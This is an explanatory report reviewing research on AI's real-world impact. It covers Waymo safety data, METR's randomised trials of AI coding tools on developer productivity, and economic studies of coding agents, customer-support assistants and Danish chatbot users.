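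The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on roads other than freeways in the same counties. Waymo takes the crashes from police records and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure for human drivers, because about a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

As an independent check, IIHS researchers reviewed companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

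| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer | Not covered |

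The two studies differ most in San Francisco and Austin. IIHS had little data for Austin. IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, which the Waymo figures in the table omit. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction across all four cities, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

The human drivers in these comparisons include people who were drunk, tired or texting, so the gap between Waymo and a sober, attentive driver must be smaller. Waymo says it can't calculate that gap from crash records because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Newer cars explain little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers in general. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

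Empty cars could also make Waymo's injury rate look lower, since nobody inside them can get hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California between July and September carried no passenger. But crashes in which an airbag inflated, which don't depend on whether anyone was in the Waymo, were also 82% lower. So there is strong evidence that, on the streets they use, Waymo's cars are in fewer crashes that injure people. That evidence doesn't cover snow, which is rare in the five areas, or freeways.

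It also doesn't extend to deaths. Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stationary cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national one, Waymo would need to drive about 580 million miles to have an 87% chance of showing that its rate was any lower. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare death rates.

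Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence that its competitors are safe.

### What caused the delay

Driverless cars took until 2020 to reach public service mainly because they were not capable enough before then. Arizona let companies test them with few restrictions, so if regulation had been the main obstacle, a company could have opened a public service there years earlier. *GM Plans to Debut Self-Driving Cars for Ride-Sharing in 2019* (Vanian, 2017) reports that GM's Ammann told investors that year that the company would decide when to remove the driver based on safety.

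Some of the delay came from the difficulty of proving that the cars were safe, a problem even perfect cars would have faced. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving nonstop could cover 275 million miles in four months, but no company could responsibly release 4,000 unproven cars to test whether they were safe. Kalra recommended starting with limited trials in easy conditions and expanding as the evidence built up, and Waymo has expanded in roughly that way.

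How much proof people demand depends partly on their values. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* points out that people tolerate few mistakes from machines, although human drivers killed more than 37,000 Americans in 2016. A society that accepted cars slightly safer than the average driver would have them sooner than one that insisted on near perfection.

Regulation has mattered more since the cars became good enough. California's utilities regulator did not approve Waymo's expansion across 18 counties until August 2026. Kalra told Congress that federal rules also capped safety-based exemptions for unusual designs at 2,500 vehicles a year. The cap was a serious constraint for cars without steering wheels, such as Ford's, but Waymo avoided it by using cars with steering wheels.

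Cost is probably now the greater limit in cities where Waymo already has permission. Each new city needs cars and places to charge and clean them, and Waymo borrowed $5 billion in September 2026 to pay for expansion. Driverless cars also still need some human labour. In California, remote staff helped stopped cars about four times per hundred rides, or once every 200 miles. The cars needed this help at the same rate with or without a paying passenger, so empty miles added to the cost.

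These causes still overlap. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides fell in July and August before reaching a record in September. Growth has been fast, but from a tiny base. All of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 amount to about 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year.

### Is office work likely to follow the same path?

Mistakes are easier to catch and correct in most office work than in driving, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of slow progress where failures are dangerous. A supervisor in a moving car has a second or two to notice a mistake, while a lawyer can take an afternoon to check a draft contract and a programmer can undo a bad change to the code.

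Supervision can also cancel more of the savings in taxis than in office work. A taxi company whose cars each need help only once a day saves almost nothing if it still has to pay a safety driver in every car. An AI system that drafts ten letters and gets one wrong may still save a firm time if checking is quick. AI can therefore make money in offices at error rates too high for driverless taxis, so the long wait for those taxis is a poor guide to how soon AI assistants will be useful.

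Firms can also measure error rates in ordinary office work far more easily than death rates on the road. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 300 error-free tasks in a row would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. A busy claims department could run that test in a week.

Other AI work is more like driving when nobody checks it and mistakes are hard to reverse. A payment to a fraudster, a leaked medical file or a missed court deadline may be impossible to undo. To show that such an error happens less than once in a million tasks, a firm would need to complete about three million tasks without one, and the test itself could do harm.

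Human checkers are also less dependable than they seem. IIHS warns that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous, so drivers lose concentration and come to trust the system too much. Similarly, a clerk who has approved 200 correct invoices may not read the next one carefully. As AI makes fewer mistakes, checkers have less reason to stay alert, so a firm can't assume they will catch the few that remain.

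If an AI system for office work became reliable enough to use without anyone checking its output, it could spread faster than robotaxis have. Waymo's weekly rides grew about fiftyfold in roughly three years, even though the company had to buy and maintain cars to provide them. A software company can serve another office without building anything there, although the office would still have to adapt its procedures.

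## The 2025 developer slowdown trial and what followed

By early 2025, AI systems were scoring well on programming benchmarks, and programmers can easily undo most mistakes, so AI seemed likely to help experienced programmers. METR, the research organisation where Kwa, West and colleagues devised the time horizon, ran a randomised trial to measure how much it helped. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI tools made the developers slower.

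### How the trial worked

Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. They worked on open-source projects to which they had already contributed for an average of five years, making an average of 1,500 changes each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and most had strict standards for accepting new code.

Each developer listed work they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke it into tasks of two hours or less where they could. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI.

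On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but not generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested. METR paid them $150 an hour.

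Fixing the tasks in advance avoided a weakness of some earlier field experiments, which counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for example by writing wordier code. Every developer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, so a fast developer brought down the average time in both groups.

### Estimating the effect

Becker and colleagues used the equation

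log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

where AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the developer's own estimate of how long the task would take without AI. β is the average difference in log time between tasks with AI and tasks without it that had the same forecast. The percentage change in time is then e^β − 1.

Logarithms suit effects that grow in proportion to how long a task takes. If AI makes every task take a fifth longer, it adds 6 minutes to a half-hour task and 24 minutes to a two-hour one, but it raises the natural logarithm of both times by the same amount, about 0.18.

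The forecast corrects for chance differences in difficulty between the two randomly assigned groups of tasks. The tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, since developers had expected them to take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Tasks took 34% longer with AI in the raw averages, but 19% longer once the equation adjusted for difficulty.

METR (2026) later gave a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. On the log scale, that corresponds to a β of 0.174 with a standard error of about 0.079 (0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.079 gives 0.019 to 0.329). There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain. A task that took 100 minutes without AI might have taken between 102 and 139 minutes with it.

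### Feeling faster while working slower

METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers, before the work | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers, after the work | −20% | 80 minutes |
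| Measured in the trial | +19% | 119 minutes |

The experts knew how the trial worked and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast, but none of the machine learning experts predicted a slowdown.

More strangely, the developers still believed AI had saved them time after they had done the work. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Although they overestimated the overall saving, they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some idea of where AI would help. On tasks where they forecast a saving of a third or more, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown was larger where they had forecast smaller savings.

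The screen recordings suggest another reason. METR labelled what developers were doing in 74 usable recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. That kind of work may be less tiring. One developer said that tasks with AI felt like less effort, though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and some of them may have been working more slowly in exchange for less effort without knowing it.

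The gap makes surveys weaker evidence of uplift. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warned that there were reasons to doubt so large a figure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had cited, partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. But the trial's result can't be used to correct other surveys. The developers were off by about 40 percentage points on these tasks with these tools, and people doing other work could be off by more, by less or in the other direction.

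### Why the developers slowed down

Becker and colleagues looked into 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found some evidence for five, unclear evidence on nine and evidence against six. They describe these results as speculative because most of the checks split 246 tasks into smaller groups.

Over-optimism, one of the five factors, explains how AI could slow developers by 19% even though they were free to ignore it. A slowdown that large required them to keep using AI when it didn't help, and people who believe a tool saves them a fifth of their time have good reason to keep using it.

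The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and starting again by hand. On tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

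The remaining three explanations concern the projects. The AI did worse in large, complicated codebases, where it sometimes changed unrelated parts of a file. It also had no access to knowledge that nobody had written down. An experienced contributor might know that an odd-looking line has to stay because some users have old data, but the AI would not have that information. Finally, these developers were already so good at working on their own projects that AI had little room to make them faster. They slowed down more on the kinds of task in which they rated themselves expert. AI could help a lot with unfamiliar tasks. A developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone records a change, thought that AI had saved three hours.

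One participant was the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project of over a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. Cursor's agent wrote tests that ignored the project's conventions, although neighbouring folders contained dozens of examples. The maintainer refined the prompt until the agent could produce three or four good tests in a row, but then it would go badly wrong and need restarting. A batch of tests that the maintainer had expected to finish in an hour took 4 hours 20 minutes. Another model kept using a constant that was not in the official web standard.

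Estimates for individual tasks were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, both with AI and without, so any single overrun is weak evidence about the cause. The maintainer's impression of the work is more informative. The maintainer found getting the agent to do everything an enjoyable game, more engaging than writing repetitive code by hand. On tasks without AI, the maintainer just sat down and typed, working in familiar code, and being recorded discouraged distractions.

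These complaints help explain how a model can do well on a programming benchmark and still slow a programmer down. METR had early evidence that AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the core of a task right on several of these projects, but usually left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that only runs the code would count such work as a success, even though a developer would still have to finish it. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would still reject about half of newer agents' solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

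Becker and colleagues also checked whether the trial itself had produced the slowdown. On tasks with both self-reported times and screen recordings, the two measures gave slowdowns of 24% and 25%. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were also 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor did not explain the slowdown. About 12% of tasks had received no response from a reviewer by the end of the trial. Assuming an extra hour of work on these tasks in only one group still gave a slowdown of 14% or 23%, depending on which group. Developers used AI when it was not allowed in 3 of 54 recordings, and in about one recording in six they did not use it when it was allowed. Both make the groups more alike, which would normally make an effect of AI harder to detect.

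### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, but METR randomised each task, so the comparison rests on 246 tasks. The estimates showed a slowdown for 12 of the 16, so the result didn't come from just a few slow people. The small sample matters more for generalising to other developers. The equation treats every task as a separate observation, so its confidence interval leaves out most of the uncertainty about whether 16 other developers would have reacted to AI in the same way.

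Critics can also point out that the developers had little practice. Almost all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before, and METR's training was part of a half-hour call. The data give this objection limited support. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made no real difference. However, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI. The skill may take a long time to learn, the developer may have been unusual, or, as METR suggests, heavy users may get slower at working without AI. The jsdom maintainer had hardly used coding agents before but doubted that inexperience was the cause, because the agent was easy to learn.

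The objection about familiar code is correct, and METR makes it too. A programmer starting a small project from scratch, or working on someone else's code, has less of a knowledge advantage over the AI, and the trial doesn't rule out that AI saves a lot of time in those cases. Earlier experiments with small, self-contained tasks had found that AI made programmers faster. But maintaining a large, old codebase with people who know it well is ordinary software work, so the trial is evidence against the assumption that a high benchmark score means faster work everywhere.

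The trial's result may also be out of date, since most of the work took place in February and March 2025. The developer Simon Willison (2026) recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that he didn't rely on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, until Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November, because he had to correct it too often to feel any clear benefit. He says that with the new model, the agent usually got everyday problems right and was clearly faster than he was. This is one person's impression, and the trial gave people reason to distrust such impressions, but it is still a good reason not to quote the 19% as a fact about coding agents in late 2026.

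### The second trial and the developers who refused

To follow the trend, METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with the same basic design, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers brought more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, including smaller and newer projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the data were too unreliable to show how much AI now helped.

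The estimates were as follows, where a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Some people cited this as proof that AI now makes developers 18% more productive, a misreading that *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) tries to correct. The figure comes from ten people, and its confidence interval includes zero. The change since the first trial is more interesting because, if the two estimates are treated as independent, a swing from +19% to −18% in task time is larger than sampling error would usually produce. However, only some of the original developers came back, and they did different tasks for less money.

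The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants had to give it up for about half of their tasks, and more and more developers declined to take part. One developer from the first trial was torn between helping the research and using AI. Another compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers lost much less money by declining.

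This is selection bias, in which the people and tasks in a study differ systematically from those the researchers want to learn about. A coin toss can't remove it, because the coin only assigns the tasks that developers submit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

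Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six. If the developer submits all ten, the average time with AI is 80 minutes, and the measured saving is 20%. If the developer leaves out three of the four that AI speeds up, the average for the remaining seven is about 93 minutes, and the measured saving falls to 7%. If the developer leaves out all four, the measured saving is zero. The measured saving also shrinks when the developers who gain most from AI refuse to join the trial.

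METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the time that AI saved these developers. That depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with. In the first trial, AI slowed them less on tasks where they expected it to save more time, which is some evidence that they do know. But the trial also showed that developers can be badly wrong about the average effect. A refusal shows that a developer values AI, perhaps for comfort as well as speed, but not how many minutes it saves. METR adds that most developers and tasks were unaffected, which limits the bias, although the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI.

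Newer tools made time measurements less reliable. Some developers switched to an unrelated task while an agent worked, so it was hard to say how long either task had taken. A few left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others said that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI.

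AI also changes which tasks developers choose. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, also from May 2026, METR distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value, which can differ widely. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a chart tool in 2 hours that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The gain on this new task is tenfold. But without AI, the developer would have spent those 2 hours fixing bugs instead. If the tool is worth as much to the project as 4 hours of bug fixing, the gain in value is twofold. If AI doesn't speed up bug fixing, the gain on old tasks is zero. METR's trials measured time on tasks that developers were willing to do by hand, so their results are closest to the gain on old tasks.

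METR considered several ways around these problems. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more people to go without AI. Randomly assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the assignment, but half of them would have to give up AI entirely, so even more would refuse. Records of ordinary work avoid refusals because nobody has to change how they work. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from her colleagues to set an upper limit on the productivity gain, according to METR's summary. The remaining option was to give everyone the same task.

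### The fixed-task pilot

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of November, describes a pilot of that approach. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked participants to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further on new examples). They randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to work, not counting time when only the AI was working.

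Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design avoids most of the problems in the second trial. People who would refuse to work without AI can take part, because nobody has to give it up. Participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best, because there is only one task. The result is also easy to score, since it depends only on whether the script runs faster.

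But a single task is a narrow basis for a claim about research, and this one is well suited to AI because an agent can time the script after every change and see at once whether it helped. The jsdom maintainer had no such measure of whether a test followed the project's conventions. The 1.8 figure is therefore not an estimate of how much faster the developers from 2025 would now do their own work with Fable 5.

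The pilot also cannot show how much faster people work with AI than without it, because every participant had AI. Fable 5 users were 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 users, but their speed relative to people without AI depends on how much Opus 4.6 helped or hindered. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast on this task, Fable 5 made them roughly 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the 2025 tools slowed the first trial's developers, Fable 5 users would be only about 1.5 times as fast as people without AI. To find out, METR would need a third group to spend eight hours on the script without AI. More developers might agree to that than to giving up AI for half of their tasks, because it is a smaller request.

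## From faster tasks to finished output: software firms, call centres and Danish workplaces

METR's trials measured how long developers took on individual tasks. A company that pays for AI tools also wants to know whether they help it ship more software, serve more customers or operate with fewer staff. Several teams of economists have used company and government records to measure how much the gains on individual tasks contribute to these results.

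### Coding agents at 718 software firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track their engineering teams' work. The August version of the study covers about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed work items and meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records also show when each firm began using AI coding tools.

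Because firms chose when to adopt AI, Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. Suppose firm A starts using coding agents in March and firm B in September. By August, A's developers have gone from 100 code submissions a week to 130, and B's from 100 to 107. B's increase of 7 is used to estimate how much A's submissions would have risen without agents, so the estimated effect is 30 minus 7, or 23 submissions a week. The study combines many such comparisons.

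The method assumes that A and B would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because how long a firm takes to adopt a tool depends on security checks, legal approval and pilots, which vary for reasons unrelated to growth. But if firms tended to buy agents just as they started a big project, the method would wrongly attribute some of the extra code to the agents.

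Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat window, had small effects. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests (sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review) by 23%.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved "issues" in Jira, a task-tracking program. An issue might be a bug to fix, and it counts as resolved once the new code is in use. After firms adopted agents, the number of resolved issues rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12%. If teams had moved on to bigger issues, the count would have understated the gain. To check for this, they used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

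They revised the study on 14 November, adding data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the new results show a larger gain in finished work.

| Change after adopting coding agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant, above +12% ruled out | +14%, borderline significant |
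| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |

The new estimate for resolved issues is above the old ceiling, so the claim that agents had no detectable effect on finished work is out of date. Pass-through is still low. The percentage gain in resolved issues is about two fifths of the gain in pull requests and less than a third of the gain in lines of code. The two versions cover different sets of firms and different periods, so the increase is only weak evidence that pass-through is improving.

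### Why the extra code got stuck

Code review was the main bottleneck. In the August data, the average review took 49% longer after firms adopted agents, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). Reviewers asked for changes to about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%. The average pull request had not become significantly larger, so size doesn't explain the extra work.

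The AI-generated code may have needed more repair, or firms may have become stricter about reviewing code. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the only senior engineer who could approve changes on a project could look at the junior's work about once a week. The junior also said that after AI-generated code caused outages, a new rule required senior approval for such code. A rule like that slows review even when the code is good.

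Firms responded by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. The November version estimates that labour fell by 23% in coding and rose by 43% in review. But firms can't expand review quickly by hiring, because reviewers need to know the code, and in 83% of reviews the reviewer already knew it. AI review tools had not made up the shortfall either. Nearly 80% of firms had used them by March 2026, but they were involved in only 11% of pull requests.

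Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers were catching the extra mistakes, though he notes that the study has no data on outages, which can matter much more than the number of bugs.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories and found that code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But reviews changed the same way in repositories without agents, so the agents probably weren't the cause.

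### No detectable effect on jobs at these firms

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment. The August estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, counted from LinkedIn profiles. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only falls of more than 13.8%, so agents could have reduced engineering jobs by a tenth without the study detecting it.

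Even a large rise in productivity might not reduce the number of developers. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, reports that software output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, while total output rose faster, so employment grew. TPRI accepts that this pattern could end, as similar patterns have in other industries.

### How a bottleneck shrinks a gain

Suppose a software feature takes 100 days to deliver, of which coding takes 30, and AI makes coding twice as fast. The feature now takes 85 days, so delivery is about 18% faster:

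1 / (0.70 + 0.30/2) = 1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18

The example's 30% share for coding is realistic. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code take 25% to 35% of the development cycle. Over that range, doubling the speed of coding makes delivery 14% to 21% faster. If coding took no time, the feature in the example would still take 70 days, making delivery 43% faster.

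The gain is smaller if faster coding slows down another step. If review originally took 20 of the 100 days and now takes 49% longer, the delay adds almost ten days, and delivery is only about 5% faster. If review originally took 31 days, the whole gain disappears. This calculation covers the time to deliver one feature. Developers can start another feature while waiting for a review, so a firm's total output may suffer less than its delivery times.

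### From lines of code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that gains also shrank for individual developers. They combined public activity on GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of AI use, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers with no recorded AI use in the same year would have been a worse comparison group because many were probably using AI privately.

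The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

| Stage of production | Output after adoption, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
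| Releases | 1.3 times |

Pipeline Mag reports that a newer version of the study, covering more than 500,000 developers, found gains of 240% in commits and 80% in projects, but still only 30% in releases.

These gains in code are far larger than those Chen and Stratton found, partly because Demirer and colleagues studied people who had taken up the tools, while Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at a firm, including people who hardly used them. Someone may also adopt an agent because they are about to start a busy period of coding, which would exaggerate the agent's estimated effect. Demirer and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by matching on earlier activity, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

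They summarise the shrinking gains with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with further work, such as review. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A and the further work stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

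Here θ measures how much the stage depends on the previous one, and σ is the elasticity. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much raises it by 26%, with almost nothing more to gain from unlimited code. If σ were 1, ten times as much code would more than triple the next stage's output. The low estimate means extra code is a poor substitute for the human work of checking and assembling it.

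Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 on all of them except SourceForge, where it changed little. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that companies build for their own use, which doesn't need to find customers.

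### Clear gains for programmers and support agents

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. The companies gave a random subset of their developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code completions. Across 4,867 developers, Copilot increased completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%). Less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan.

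Random assignment makes this stronger causal evidence than the studies of Jellyfish and GitHub records. But the completed tasks were pull requests, an intermediate stage of production, so the gain in released software could be much smaller than 26%.

Call centres have fewer stages between a task and the finished output. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better answers. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

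An issue resolved in a call centre is close to a finished product, because the customer gets the answer immediately and no senior colleague has to approve it. This is probably one reason the gain was easy to detect. The effect on jobs or profits is less clear. If the number of customer issues stayed the same, the company could handle them with 13% fewer working hours (1 − 1/1.15). It could instead keep the staff and shorten the queues, and then neither employment nor the number of resolved issues would change much.

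### Danish workers' time, pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard studied whether chatbots had changed pay and working hours in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including accountancy, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

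The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found that users saved an average of 3% of their work time, or just over an hour in a 37-hour week. Their earnings and recorded hours did not change detectably. That version ruled out effects larger than 1%, while the revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), rules out only effects larger than 2%. The researchers found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or reported large gains.

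If employers had turned the entire 3% saving into higher pay, earnings would have risen by only about 3%. The 2% limit therefore shows that workers didn't receive all the benefit, but they could have received half of it. The study also can't show whether workplaces produced more, because its data on firms' revenue ended in 2022.

Most users (85%) said they had put the time they saved into other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some of those tasks existed only because of AI. About 8% of users had entirely new tasks where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, compared with about 18% where employers promoted them. More than a third of these new tasks involved checking the AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

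Workers used chatbots much more when their employers supported it. Without that support, 41% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and provided training, the figures were 93% and 28%, and 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not differ from others in employment, total pay or hiring, even when they also supplied the tools and training. The number of young workers in the affected occupations fell in Denmark, as in the United States, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms adopting chatbots were not driving the decline.

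Comparing users with non-users misses any effect the two groups share. If chatbots lowered pay throughout an occupation, both groups would earn less and the comparison would show no difference between them. The records also end in December 2024, before most coding agents were available, so the Danish results are poor evidence about the effects of AI in late 2026.

### Why the results differ

| Study | AI | Outcome | Result |
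| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cui and colleagues | Code completion | Completed tasks (pull requests) | +26% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested replies | Customer issues resolved per hour | +15% |
| Chen and Stratton, November version | Coding agents | Resolved software issues | +14%, borderline |
| Demirer and colleagues | Code completion and agents | Software releases | +30% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbots | Earnings and hours | No detectable effect, above 2% ruled out |

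Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. In the GitHub study, the same developers with the same tools produced over 17 times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases, so a company could use either figure to describe its productivity. Earnings are an even less direct measure, because they depend on both the size of the gain and how workers and employers divide it.

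Gains also depend on workers' experience. Novices gained most in the call centre and the Copilot experiments, while experts working on code they knew well slowed down in METR's first trial. A company with mostly recent recruits might therefore gain more than one with experienced staff. But if novices produce more code, their experienced colleagues have more to review, so the company gains less than the increase in the novices' output would suggest.

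How much faster tasks increase finished output depends partly on the type of work. A support agent usually deals with one customer at a time, whereas a code change has to work with the code around it, and other people have to approve it.

Newer AI tools have had larger effects where researchers could compare generations directly. In the GitHub study, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. The gain in commits rose from about 40% to 180%. Better tools therefore increased finished output, but they increased code writing by much more.

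### Slow adjustment or a lasting limit?

DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* asks whether gains shrink because of something fundamental to software engineering or because companies haven't yet adapted to agents. Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of Chen and Stratton's study, suggests several explanations, including that firms may be using AI mainly for low-risk maintenance and that they may be spending the saved time on testing or more thorough reviews. Firms might use AI for riskier work as managers gain confidence. Extra testing and review would already be a benefit, but a count of new features would miss it.

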